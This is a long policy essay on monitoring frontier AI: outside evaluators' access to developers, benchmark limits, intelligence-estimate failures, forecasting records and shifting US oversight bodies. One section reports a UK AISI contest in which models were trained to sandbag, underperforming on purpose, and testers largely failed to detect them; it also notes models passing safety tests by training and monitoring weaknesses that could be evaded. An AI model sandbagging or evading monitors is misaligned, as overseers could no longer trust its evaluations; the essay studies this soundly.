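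METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the same subject in the August report, this time with extensive internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had on July 15, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and said the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

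A company that sets its own threshold has an interest in concluding that it hasn't crossed that threshold. In May, METR could show that Anthropic's evidence was weak. By November, METR could also dispute the company's interpretation of its own alarm, which is much more useful to an official deciding whether to act.

### Finding AI's traces in government documents

Outsiders can monitor governments as well as companies. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian worked out from share prices that the new hydrogen bomb used lithium as its fusion fuel. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) cite this case in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* as an example of a secret leaving traces in public data. In a pilot study presented in July, they looked for traces of AI in what the American and Chinese governments publish.

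They collected 3,068 documents from ten sources, six Chinese and four American. Documents from 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, served as a baseline for those from 2024 to April 2026. They ran every document through Pangram, a commercial program that divides a text into sections and estimates what share of them AI wrote. All ten sources scored close to zero in 2021, but by 2026 four showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. The average share was 7% across the Chinese sources and 5% across the American ones.

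The table gives the results for the sources that Atkinson and O'Bryan discuss most closely.

| Source | Documents from 2026 | Average share flagged as AI-written | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's internet regulator | 100 | 13% | 7% to 19% |
| China's science ministry | 42 | 11% | 2% to 21% |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 10% | 4% to 17% |
| News from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 13 | 8% | 0% to 20% |
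| AI-related documents in the US Federal Register | 86 | No sign of AI | Not given |
| News from the White House science office | 5 | No sign of AI | Not given |

The Chinese signs were strongest in offices close to policy, such as the regulator that writes many of the country's generative AI rules, while the American signs were in essays and publicity. This contrast is only suggestive, because the White House result comes from five documents and the DARPA result from 13.

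The method is cheap, and researchers can repeat it without permission. US agencies have to publish lists of how they use AI, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and government auditors have found other agencies' lists incomplete or inaccurate. A journalist or legislator could use a sudden rise in one source's score to decide where to ask questions.

A high score doesn't show what the AI did, because the program can't reliably tell whether AI drafted a document or polished it. An essay in an army journal may also reflect its writer's habits more than the army's. Writers can evade detection by rewording their text. There is little independent evidence of how well Pangram works in Chinese, so some of the difference between the two countries could come from the detector. Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that people might use such scores to make false accusations, or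 take them as proof that a rival is adopting AI faster. Pangram helped pay for the study. Independent tests had already rated its detector the best available, but a replication with a different detector and different funding would be more convincing.

### Who pays, who grants access and who approves publication

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But the companies give it free use of their models, which it needs for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. If a company withdrew this access, METR's work would become slower and more expensive.

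Personal ties may be harder to manage than money. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered a job to a co-author of METR's November report during the project. The researcher declined, and METR's new rules would require anyone in that position to withdraw from the project. No METR employee held shares in Anthropic at the time, but METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies. Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board.

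METR could also be biased the other way, because people who join a group that studies catastrophic risk may expect to find it. Its record in 2026 is somewhat reassuring, since it agreed with Anthropic three times that the risk was low. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration either.

Data analysts can have conflicts of interest too. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for its FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the questions. Epoch AI also acknowledged that it should have been more open about this with the mathematicians who wrote the questions.

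Developers also decide which evaluators to give access to. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic set out in October 2026.

| Level | Example | What the evaluator can see | Who approves publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic |
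| Second | None named | More information | The evaluator, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | The evaluator, with similar limits |

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems, though they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, and that OpenAI has promised a similar scheme.

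Anthropic compares this arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, while METR's access depends on company policy. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to.

METR's new terms give it more freedom to publish than it had for the October review. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Reuters reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, so the new terms were a real concession by Anthropic.

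Redactions can still remove the evidence readers need. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish defended the heavy redactions to METR's November work but accepted that they make it "harder for others to check". METR could tell readers that important findings were missing, but readers who doubted its estimate had no way to test it.

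### Proposals for protecting independence

The simplest proposal is to improve the terms of access. On October 14, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and to let evaluators disclose any limits on what they saw. Private interviews matter because an employee may not mention a problem in front of a manager. But better terms don't help an evaluator with too few people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic could admit more evaluators, but then more outsiders would know its secrets.

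In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) would rely less on evaluators' judgement and have companies publish more of the evidence. Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A financial auditor can check accounts against agreed rules, but AI companies seldom make standard safety claims that anyone could check in the same way. A model may also score well on a safety test because its training taught it to pass. More researchers would have to examine the evidence before they could agree on a standard.

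McCandlish's concern about helping others go faster is a strong reason to withhold training methods, but a weaker reason to withhold examples of poor monitoring, like those in the August report. Such examples might help someone get around the monitoring while the weakness lasts. Once Anthropic has fixed the weakness, it could publish the examples with much less risk.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers assess models for the government. The Pentagon already sponsors several with experience in AI and computer security, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money, and they have secure buildings and suitable staff. The federation admits that another assessor would add time and cost. The centers would also be much less independent of the government than of companies, because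 the Pentagon pays them and they would be checking decisions made by the Pentagon and the NSA, which is part of it.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that government license several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and the law would protect a developer that met a higher standard of care from lawsuits over harm its customers did with its models. The certifiers would compete on cost and methods, which should let them adapt faster than a single regulator could. But people harmed by a certified model could lose the chance to sue its maker, and developers might pick the most lenient certifier. Ball's plan includes government oversight to stop certifiers from lowering their standards to attract developers. Officials would need enough expertise to recognise a lenient certifier, and they would have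 no settled standard to judge it against until researchers agree on how to measure the risk.

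## How do the estimates go wrong?

Mistakes can happen even with good access to a company. A tester may measure a model badly, an analyst may draw the wrong conclusion from a good measurement, or a minister may misread a sound conclusion. Each mistake needs a different remedy. For example, sharper satellite images won't help a minister who takes "possible" to mean "likely".

### Why a test can't show the most a model can do

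A test score shows only the minimum a model can do, because a model that fails may have had poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Even that minimum takes some interpretation. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) points out that inferring ability from a score means assuming something about how the two are related.

A model that works in many steps needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages what happens after each step. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points more with its best scaffold than with its worst. That figure leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. One scaffold also had slightly different tools. GPT-5.5's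 scores differed by only 6 points. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold, but Anthropic's strongest model gained the most from better scaffolds on the harder questions.

Testers can also put too little effort into bringing out a model's abilities. In an earlier study that Starace cites, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of programming problems when testers made little effort and 62% when they made more. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability really describes only the test set-up if it doesn't explain what that set-up was. Starace also cites an audit of 4,766 papers, in which the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's capability index. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, that is a delay of about nine months.

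### Tests that models have outgrown

METR measures tasks by how long they take people, and fits a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. If the model succeeds at nearly every task, that length is beyond the longest tasks tested, and small changes in the results change the estimate a lot.

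| Success on eight-hour tasks | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 75% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 26 hours |
| 85% | 108 hours |

With 20 eight-hour tasks, each extra success moves the estimate down one row.

In early 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that these models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks, which is why METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR and Epoch AI had built a set of longer tasks, MirrorCode, but according to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, some of it was already too easy for models before it was finished. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that leading benchmarks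 often stop separating the best models within two years of release.

The estimates can also be too high. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calculates that leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people may further inflate the best models' results, by 30% on METR's very tentative estimate.

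In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to the human comparison itself, arguing that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than real work, and that its times are probably too long because the people it hired knew less about each task than an employee would. When METR added tasks in November that need judgment, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. So a 12-hour horizon may understate what a model can do on well-defined software tasks with better tools, and overstate how much of an engineer's week the model could take over.

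### Models that underperform on purpose

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. A model might learn it during training even if its developer never intended that. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at UK AISI to see whether testers would notice it. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and another team had to find those two.

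After 160 hours of work, the testers had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two sandbaggers and labeled all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, which is fewer than the average of 2.5 they would have got by flipping coins.

One technique that did help was training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, which restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so it couldn't reliably show which models had been sandbagging. But an official who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be can use the higher score either way. Testers would need the developer's permission to train its model, and many agreements don't give it.

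The contest shows that testers shouldn't be very reassured when they find nothing suspicious. It can't show how common sandbagging is, because it involved only five models, two of which had been trained to underperform.

### The missile gap

Estimates can be wrong even when the measurements are good. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Intelligence agencies have made well-documented mistakes with evidence of this kind.

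After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans believed it was about to overtake the United States in long-range missiles. A National Intelligence Estimate of February 1960 forecast that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 such missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, using new satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now put the number at about four.

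Analysts had few photographs before 1961, so they estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could make and assumed that Moscow would want them quickly. But the Soviets had decided to build very few of their first, cumbersome missile and wait for a better one. Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about mass production made the high estimates more believable. The US Air Force, which stood to gain money for its own missiles, produced some of the highest estimates.

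Analysts can easily make the same mistake about AI. Counting China's power stations or Huawei's chips shows what China could build, but not what it has chosen to build. Companies boast to investors much as Khrushchev boasted to Washington, and American developers can use a Chinese threat to argue against regulation. Satellites can correct estimates of the number of data centers, as they did for missiles, but they are much less useful for judging how good a rival's training methods are.

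### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes a network of military and supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people. American intelligence had suspicions, especially after anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments grasped the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

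The institutes did real work on vaccines and medicines, so their buildings and equipment had an innocent explanation. The treaty did not provide for inspections. Some Americans also found it hard to believe that Moscow would invest heavily in weapons that Washington had given up in 1969 because it thought they had little military value.

All of these causes could apply to a secret AI project. A data center that serves customers can also automate research, no treaty gives inspectors a right to enter, and analysts may assume that a rival shares their own view of what AI is good for. Analysts who correctly suspect that a project exists may still not know its scale. The error lasted until a senior insider talked, which is a strong argument for recruiting human sources and protecting whistleblowers.

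### Iraq's weapons

In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of American, British and Australian investigators, found no stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about these weapons.

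The analysts had made the opposite mistake before. In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than the agencies had thought, and the agencies didn't want to underestimate Iraq again. Much of the case on biological weapons came from one defector, codenamed Curveball, whose story was false and whom American officers had not been able to question properly. Reports based on his account looked like separate pieces of evidence. Analysts also built new judgments on old ones without carrying over their doubts about the old ones.

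The worst habit of the analysts who assessed Iraq's weapons was to treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment. Suppose, using invented figures, that analysts put the chance of hidden weapons at 80%, and that a round of inspections would miss such weapons half the time. If one round finds nothing, the estimate should fall to 67%. After three independent rounds that find nothing, it should be 33%. Analysts who assume that Iraq would always succeed in hiding its weapons stay at 80% however many rounds find nothing.

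People who search for hidden data centers could fall into the same habit. A careful project really would be difficult to find, so finding nothing isn't fully reassuring. Analysts can guard against this habit by writing down beforehand how likely the search is to miss a project of a given size. They can also trace each report to its origin. Ten news stories about a company's progress count as one source if they all rely on that company's figures.

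### DeepSeek in January 2025

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Many Americans had expected a much larger gap. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had put the American lead at two or three years in May 2024, and the US government was counting on export controls to preserve it. A week after the release, the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

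Much of the alarm was about the $5.6 million training cost that DeepSeek gave in its technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1. DeepSeek calculated the cost from 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

Analysts could check whether so few hours were plausible. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight the model uses. V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. An H800 can do about 10^15 operations a second. To finish in that time, the chips would have had to run at about a third of their top speed, which is typical.

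The figure was therefore believable, but it covered only the final training run. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, the extra training for R1 and the price of the chips. At $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips in the cluster would have cost about $61 million. People who compared the $5.6 million with American companies' spending on data centers were comparing the cost of one training run with the cost of facilities that can be used for many.

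Whether the result was surprising depends on how fast one thought costs were falling. Dario Amodei wrote that month that V3 performed close to the level of American models seven to ten months older. He also wrote that Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training one of its own models, and that costs fell about fourfold a year. At that rate, if the older model cost $30 million, an equally good one should have cost about $11 million nine months later. DeepSeek spent less than that, but not hugely less. As DeepSeek's rival, Amodei had a reason to play down its achievement.

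Other assumptions give very different answers. If cost fell at the rate *The Closing Window* estimates for compute, a factor of 3 to 60 a year, the expected price would be between $13 million and $1.4 million. DeepSeek's run would be a striking success if the expected price were $13 million and a disappointment if it were $1.4 million.

DeepSeek's release also did not show that export controls had failed. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 chip to China until October 2023, so a good model trained on it is little evidence of how a developer would manage without such chips. Collecting more information would not have prevented the shock. DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning model in November and published the V3 report in December, so the main facts were public for weeks before investors panicked.

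### How good are forecasts of AI progress?

Some forecasters have underestimated AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks their forecasts on the first 38 questions with known answers. On four tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasting contests in 2021 and 2023 in which participants also underestimated AI.

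These forecasters underestimated some technologies but greatly overestimated progress in carbon capture and cheap hydrogen. Individually, they also did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

Short-term forecasts for 2025 were better. The table combines the 2022 check with figures from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
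|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% chance from superforecasters, 8.6% from experts | It happened |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |

Some forecasts made in 2026 were soon out of date. In January, a METR staff member predicted that by the end of the year the best models would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The established trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours. Within weeks, the forecaster wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that 24 hours now looked too low.

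In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how long a task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed. The median expert also gave AI an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. But if the figure doubled every seven months, it would go from 3.1 hours to eight in less than ten months. The experts were in effect predicting a sharp slowdown, and officials who use such a forecast should ask what would cause that slowdown.

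In 2025, the same institute asked experts about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year for 15 years. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, as Live Science reported.

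Forecasts of AI's broader effects have a less consistent record. *AI 2027* pushed back its dates for human-level AI during 2025, and Naam finds that AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI has fallen short of influential projections. Assuming that AI will outperform top professionals in nearly all desk work this century, experts on the institute's panel put the date at 2050 and superforecasters put it at 2047. Nobody can score those dates yet. Officials also can't identify the right experts by their record, because the 2022 study found no link between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

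### What officials hear

A sound estimate can still mislead its readers. In 1951, American analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later asked colleagues who had agreed on those words what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Doubts also disappear as a document moves up the hierarchy. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear programme. The government's public version, released the same month, left out the dissents and many of the phrases that marked a statement as a judgment. A Senate committee later criticised the omissions for making the case look more certain than it was. Agencies exposed to political pressure, such as CAISI, may also soften or strengthen a finding themselves.

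Officials can also misread technical terms. One who hears that a model has a two-hour time horizon may think it can work alone for two hours, but the two hours are how long the task would take a person, and the model often finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate used to define the horizon is also an average across tasks. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks around that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that picked its tasks well could therefore rely on the model much more than "50%" suggests.

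Officials may also ignore a forecast because it doesn't help them choose between policies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends conditional forecasts, which estimate how an outcome would change under different policies. For example, analysts could estimate how far behind Chinese models would be in a year, with and without tighter rules on renting chips.

### Which remedies work?

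The easiest remedy is to state probabilities as numbers. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded almost 900,000 geopolitical forecasts into broad categories like those that analysts express in words. The rounding made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. Numbers can make an estimate seem more precise than it is, but an analyst can add a range and say what evidence would change the estimate. An official learns more from "We see a 70% chance that China's best unreleased model is four to ten months behind America's, as measured by CAISI's tests" than from "China probably remains behind", and someone can check the first estimate later.

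Intelligence agencies also teach analysts to list several explanations and test each against the evidence. The best-known technique is analysis of competing hypotheses, which focuses on the evidence against each explanation. It might have helped with Iraq, where few analysts seriously considered that Saddam Hussein had disarmed and was hiding the fact. But *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel and colleagues, 2018) found that analysts who had learned the technique did slightly worse on a test problem than colleagues who had not. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100%, then averaging across analysts, cut the error by 61%. The experiment suggests that agencies shouldn't rely on a formal procedure to consider alternatives for them, but it used one artificial problem, so it doesn't show that considering alternatives is useless.

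Separate teams can help if they are independent. In the 2022 tournament, the median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. But a team picked for its opinions can make things worse. In 1976, the CIA let outside critics who thought it was underestimating the Soviet Union write a rival assessment. The group, known as Team B, predicted that the Soviets would have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235.

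Adding more forecasters doesn't always improve an estimate either. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest between AI forecasting bots and professional human forecasters. A team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, close to a tie, while a team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points below.

An agency has to score forecasts against outcomes to know whose judgment deserves more weight. The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A superforecaster who gave the mathematics gold medal a 2.3% chance would score 0.95 on that question, an expert who gave it 8.6% would score 0.84, and someone who said 50% would score 0.25. The 50% forecast scores best here, but one question can't show who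 is the better forecaster, since a person who always says 50% will do badly over a hundred questions.

Strong evidence supports scoring forecasts. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament with thousands of volunteers. Organisers put the highest scorers, known as superforecasters, in teams. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. About an hour of training in probability also improved accuracy by roughly 10%.

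AI suits this method better than most subjects because companies release models every few weeks and many forecasts can be checked quickly. An analyst who made five forecasts a month, on questions such as how the next model will score on a test or when a data center will be finished, would have a record of 60 after a year. Agencies can check testers similarly by giving them models whose abilities somebody else already knows, as UK AISI did in its contest.

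Scoring forecasts works badly for rare disasters, because an analyst may never see one happen. A good record of forecasting test scores and data centers is only weak evidence that someone is right about catastrophe. For those judgments, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that independent critics challenge the assumptions behind the most influential models of AI progress, and that researchers keep comparing the models' predictions with events.

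## Who should do this work, and who should see the results?

An agency that scores its forecasts and states its doubts can still be of little help if companies won't talk to it or its superiors won't let it publish. A government could give the work to a civilian testing center, an intelligence agency, a regulator or an office close to the head of government.

| | Civilian testing center | Intelligence agency | Regulator | White House office |
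|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Measurement and AI, though companies pay more for the same people | Hacking, codes and foreign projects, but little on jobs or fraud | The law and the companies it supervises; often borrows technical staff | Coordination and politics; few technical staff |
| Access | What companies volunteer | What companies volunteer, plus secrets from abroad | What the law lets it demand | What other agencies pass on, plus the president's influence over companies |
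| Secrecy | Can publish most of its work | Publishes little | Publishes decisions and protects trade secrets | Releases little unless a court or Congress presses it |
| Trust | Outside scientists can check its methods | Can protect companies' secrets, but privacy groups and foreign customers are wary | Depends on its distance from the industry | Depends on what people think of the president |
| Exposure to political pressure | High if no law protects it | Moderate, since it has a large permanent staff but a politically appointed head | Lower if a law fixes its duties and its leaders' terms | Highest |

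The United States has no AI regulator. During 2026 it moved much of the work from CAISI, its civilian testing center, towards the NSA and the White House.

### How CAISI lost its public role

In June 2025, the Commerce Department gave CAISI its present mandate to follow AI capabilities at home and abroad. It asked the center to lead unclassified evaluations of AI that might threaten national security. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists the center's other tasks, which include assessing foreign AI systems and the state of international competition.

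In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days. Some officials put this down to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The next director, Chris Fall, announced the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on May 5. White House officials then told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished the executive order on frontier models.

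Trump signed the order on June 2. Soon afterwards, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted testing to give more weight to security. Other officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI, while White House adviser David Sacks warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow innovation.

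CAISI still published some work. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI came out in July. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemical risks developed through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). (The administration had by then renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reported that NIST, CAISI's parent institute, also opened a platform that grades models on exclusive data. But neither the Kimi assessment nor the benchmark included what officials had found in American models before release. People most need a government to provide those results, since anyone can download and test an open-weight Chinese model.

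### Memorandum 11 and the NSA

On June 5, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of it is about getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but several passages concern monitoring.

The director of national intelligence must "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies", from chips and data to finished applications, along with foreign AI policies that threaten American security or competitiveness. The State Department must plan how to share the findings with allies. At home, the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments had until October 3 to form partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, practising attacks on AI systems, helping to vet employees and protecting data centers. The NSA and the director of national intelligence also had to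 write standard methods for testing AI, which the government will publish "where appropriate".

The memorandum has 15 addressees, but the commerce secretary is not one of them, even though the mandate of the Commerce Department's CAISI covers both testing and foreign AI. The memorandum deals mainly with foreign rivals, theft, unreliable systems, and suppliers able to switch off an AI system that the military depends on. Trump did not order anyone to track how far American companies have automated AI research, so an agency could comply fully with the memorandum and still know more about automated research at DeepSeek than at OpenAI.

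The memorandum calls for a reserve of AI experts from outside government, which would help with staffing. LawAI had proposed a similar reserve seven months earlier.

In late August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*), and he would not confirm that any developer had shown the NSA an unreleased model (ExecutiveGov, *Tim Kosiba*). Access could mean using a company's online service, running a copy of a model on government machines, or using a model to test the defences of classified networks.

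The NSA therefore wants to use these models as well as test them. In the spring, the general who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, set up a task force to put companies' models on the most secret American networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports that the AI Security Center would supply most of the technical expertise. Daily use should teach the NSA's staff things about a model that a two-week test would miss. But the agency may be slow to report a fault that would delay a model it wants for its own operations, and may prefer to keep quiet about a hacking technique it could use itself.

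The NSA's strongest qualification is its staff. VandeHei describes a headquarters with tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors. He likens the agency's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of how it handled the encryption discoveries. Secret regulation can work well when the officials are competent and the case is urgent, but outsiders cannot tell when it works badly.

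### The White House takes charge

On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its charter, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, gives it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, or until about February 1, 2027 if the count began with the announcement. The force will also review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents. Officials expect it to leave most risk management to industry.

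The charter calls for ways to strengthen the government's response under its existing powers. This is a serious limit, because existing law probably did not require OpenAI to report the Medicare breach sooner than it did. A review confined to those powers could describe that gap without recommending the law needed to close it.

Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020 and has no background in AI research, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes. His experience there may still be useful, because the commission works mainly by requiring companies to disclose information on fixed dates and in a standard form.

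A week later, Reuters relayed a report that the White House planned to bring in three senior CAISI officials. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

The framework for testing models stayed secret. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office still refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

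In November, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* said that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. CAISI had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director. Fall had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was acting director. Some critics feared that the White House would soften or bury findings that the industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could be right, since an office can gain influence while losing some of its freedom to publish.

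On November 19 the administration announced that it was replacing Cairncross. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* cites a person who said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials. Clayton took over temporarily while the nominee awaits Senate confirmation, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Clayton now oversees the intelligence agencies, chairs the task force on AI policy and runs the office that put the June order into effect. This should reduce quarrels over who does what, but if the NSA gets an estimate wrong, the officials best placed to challenge it may all answer to Clayton.

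### Britain and France

UK AISI has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, although most of the leading developers are American.

The British institute has also been steadier. It began in November 2023 and kept working through a change of governing party the next year. It publishes test results for named models and gives away the software it uses to run tests, so other researchers can examine its methods. In December 2025 it published a report on trends across two years of its testing.

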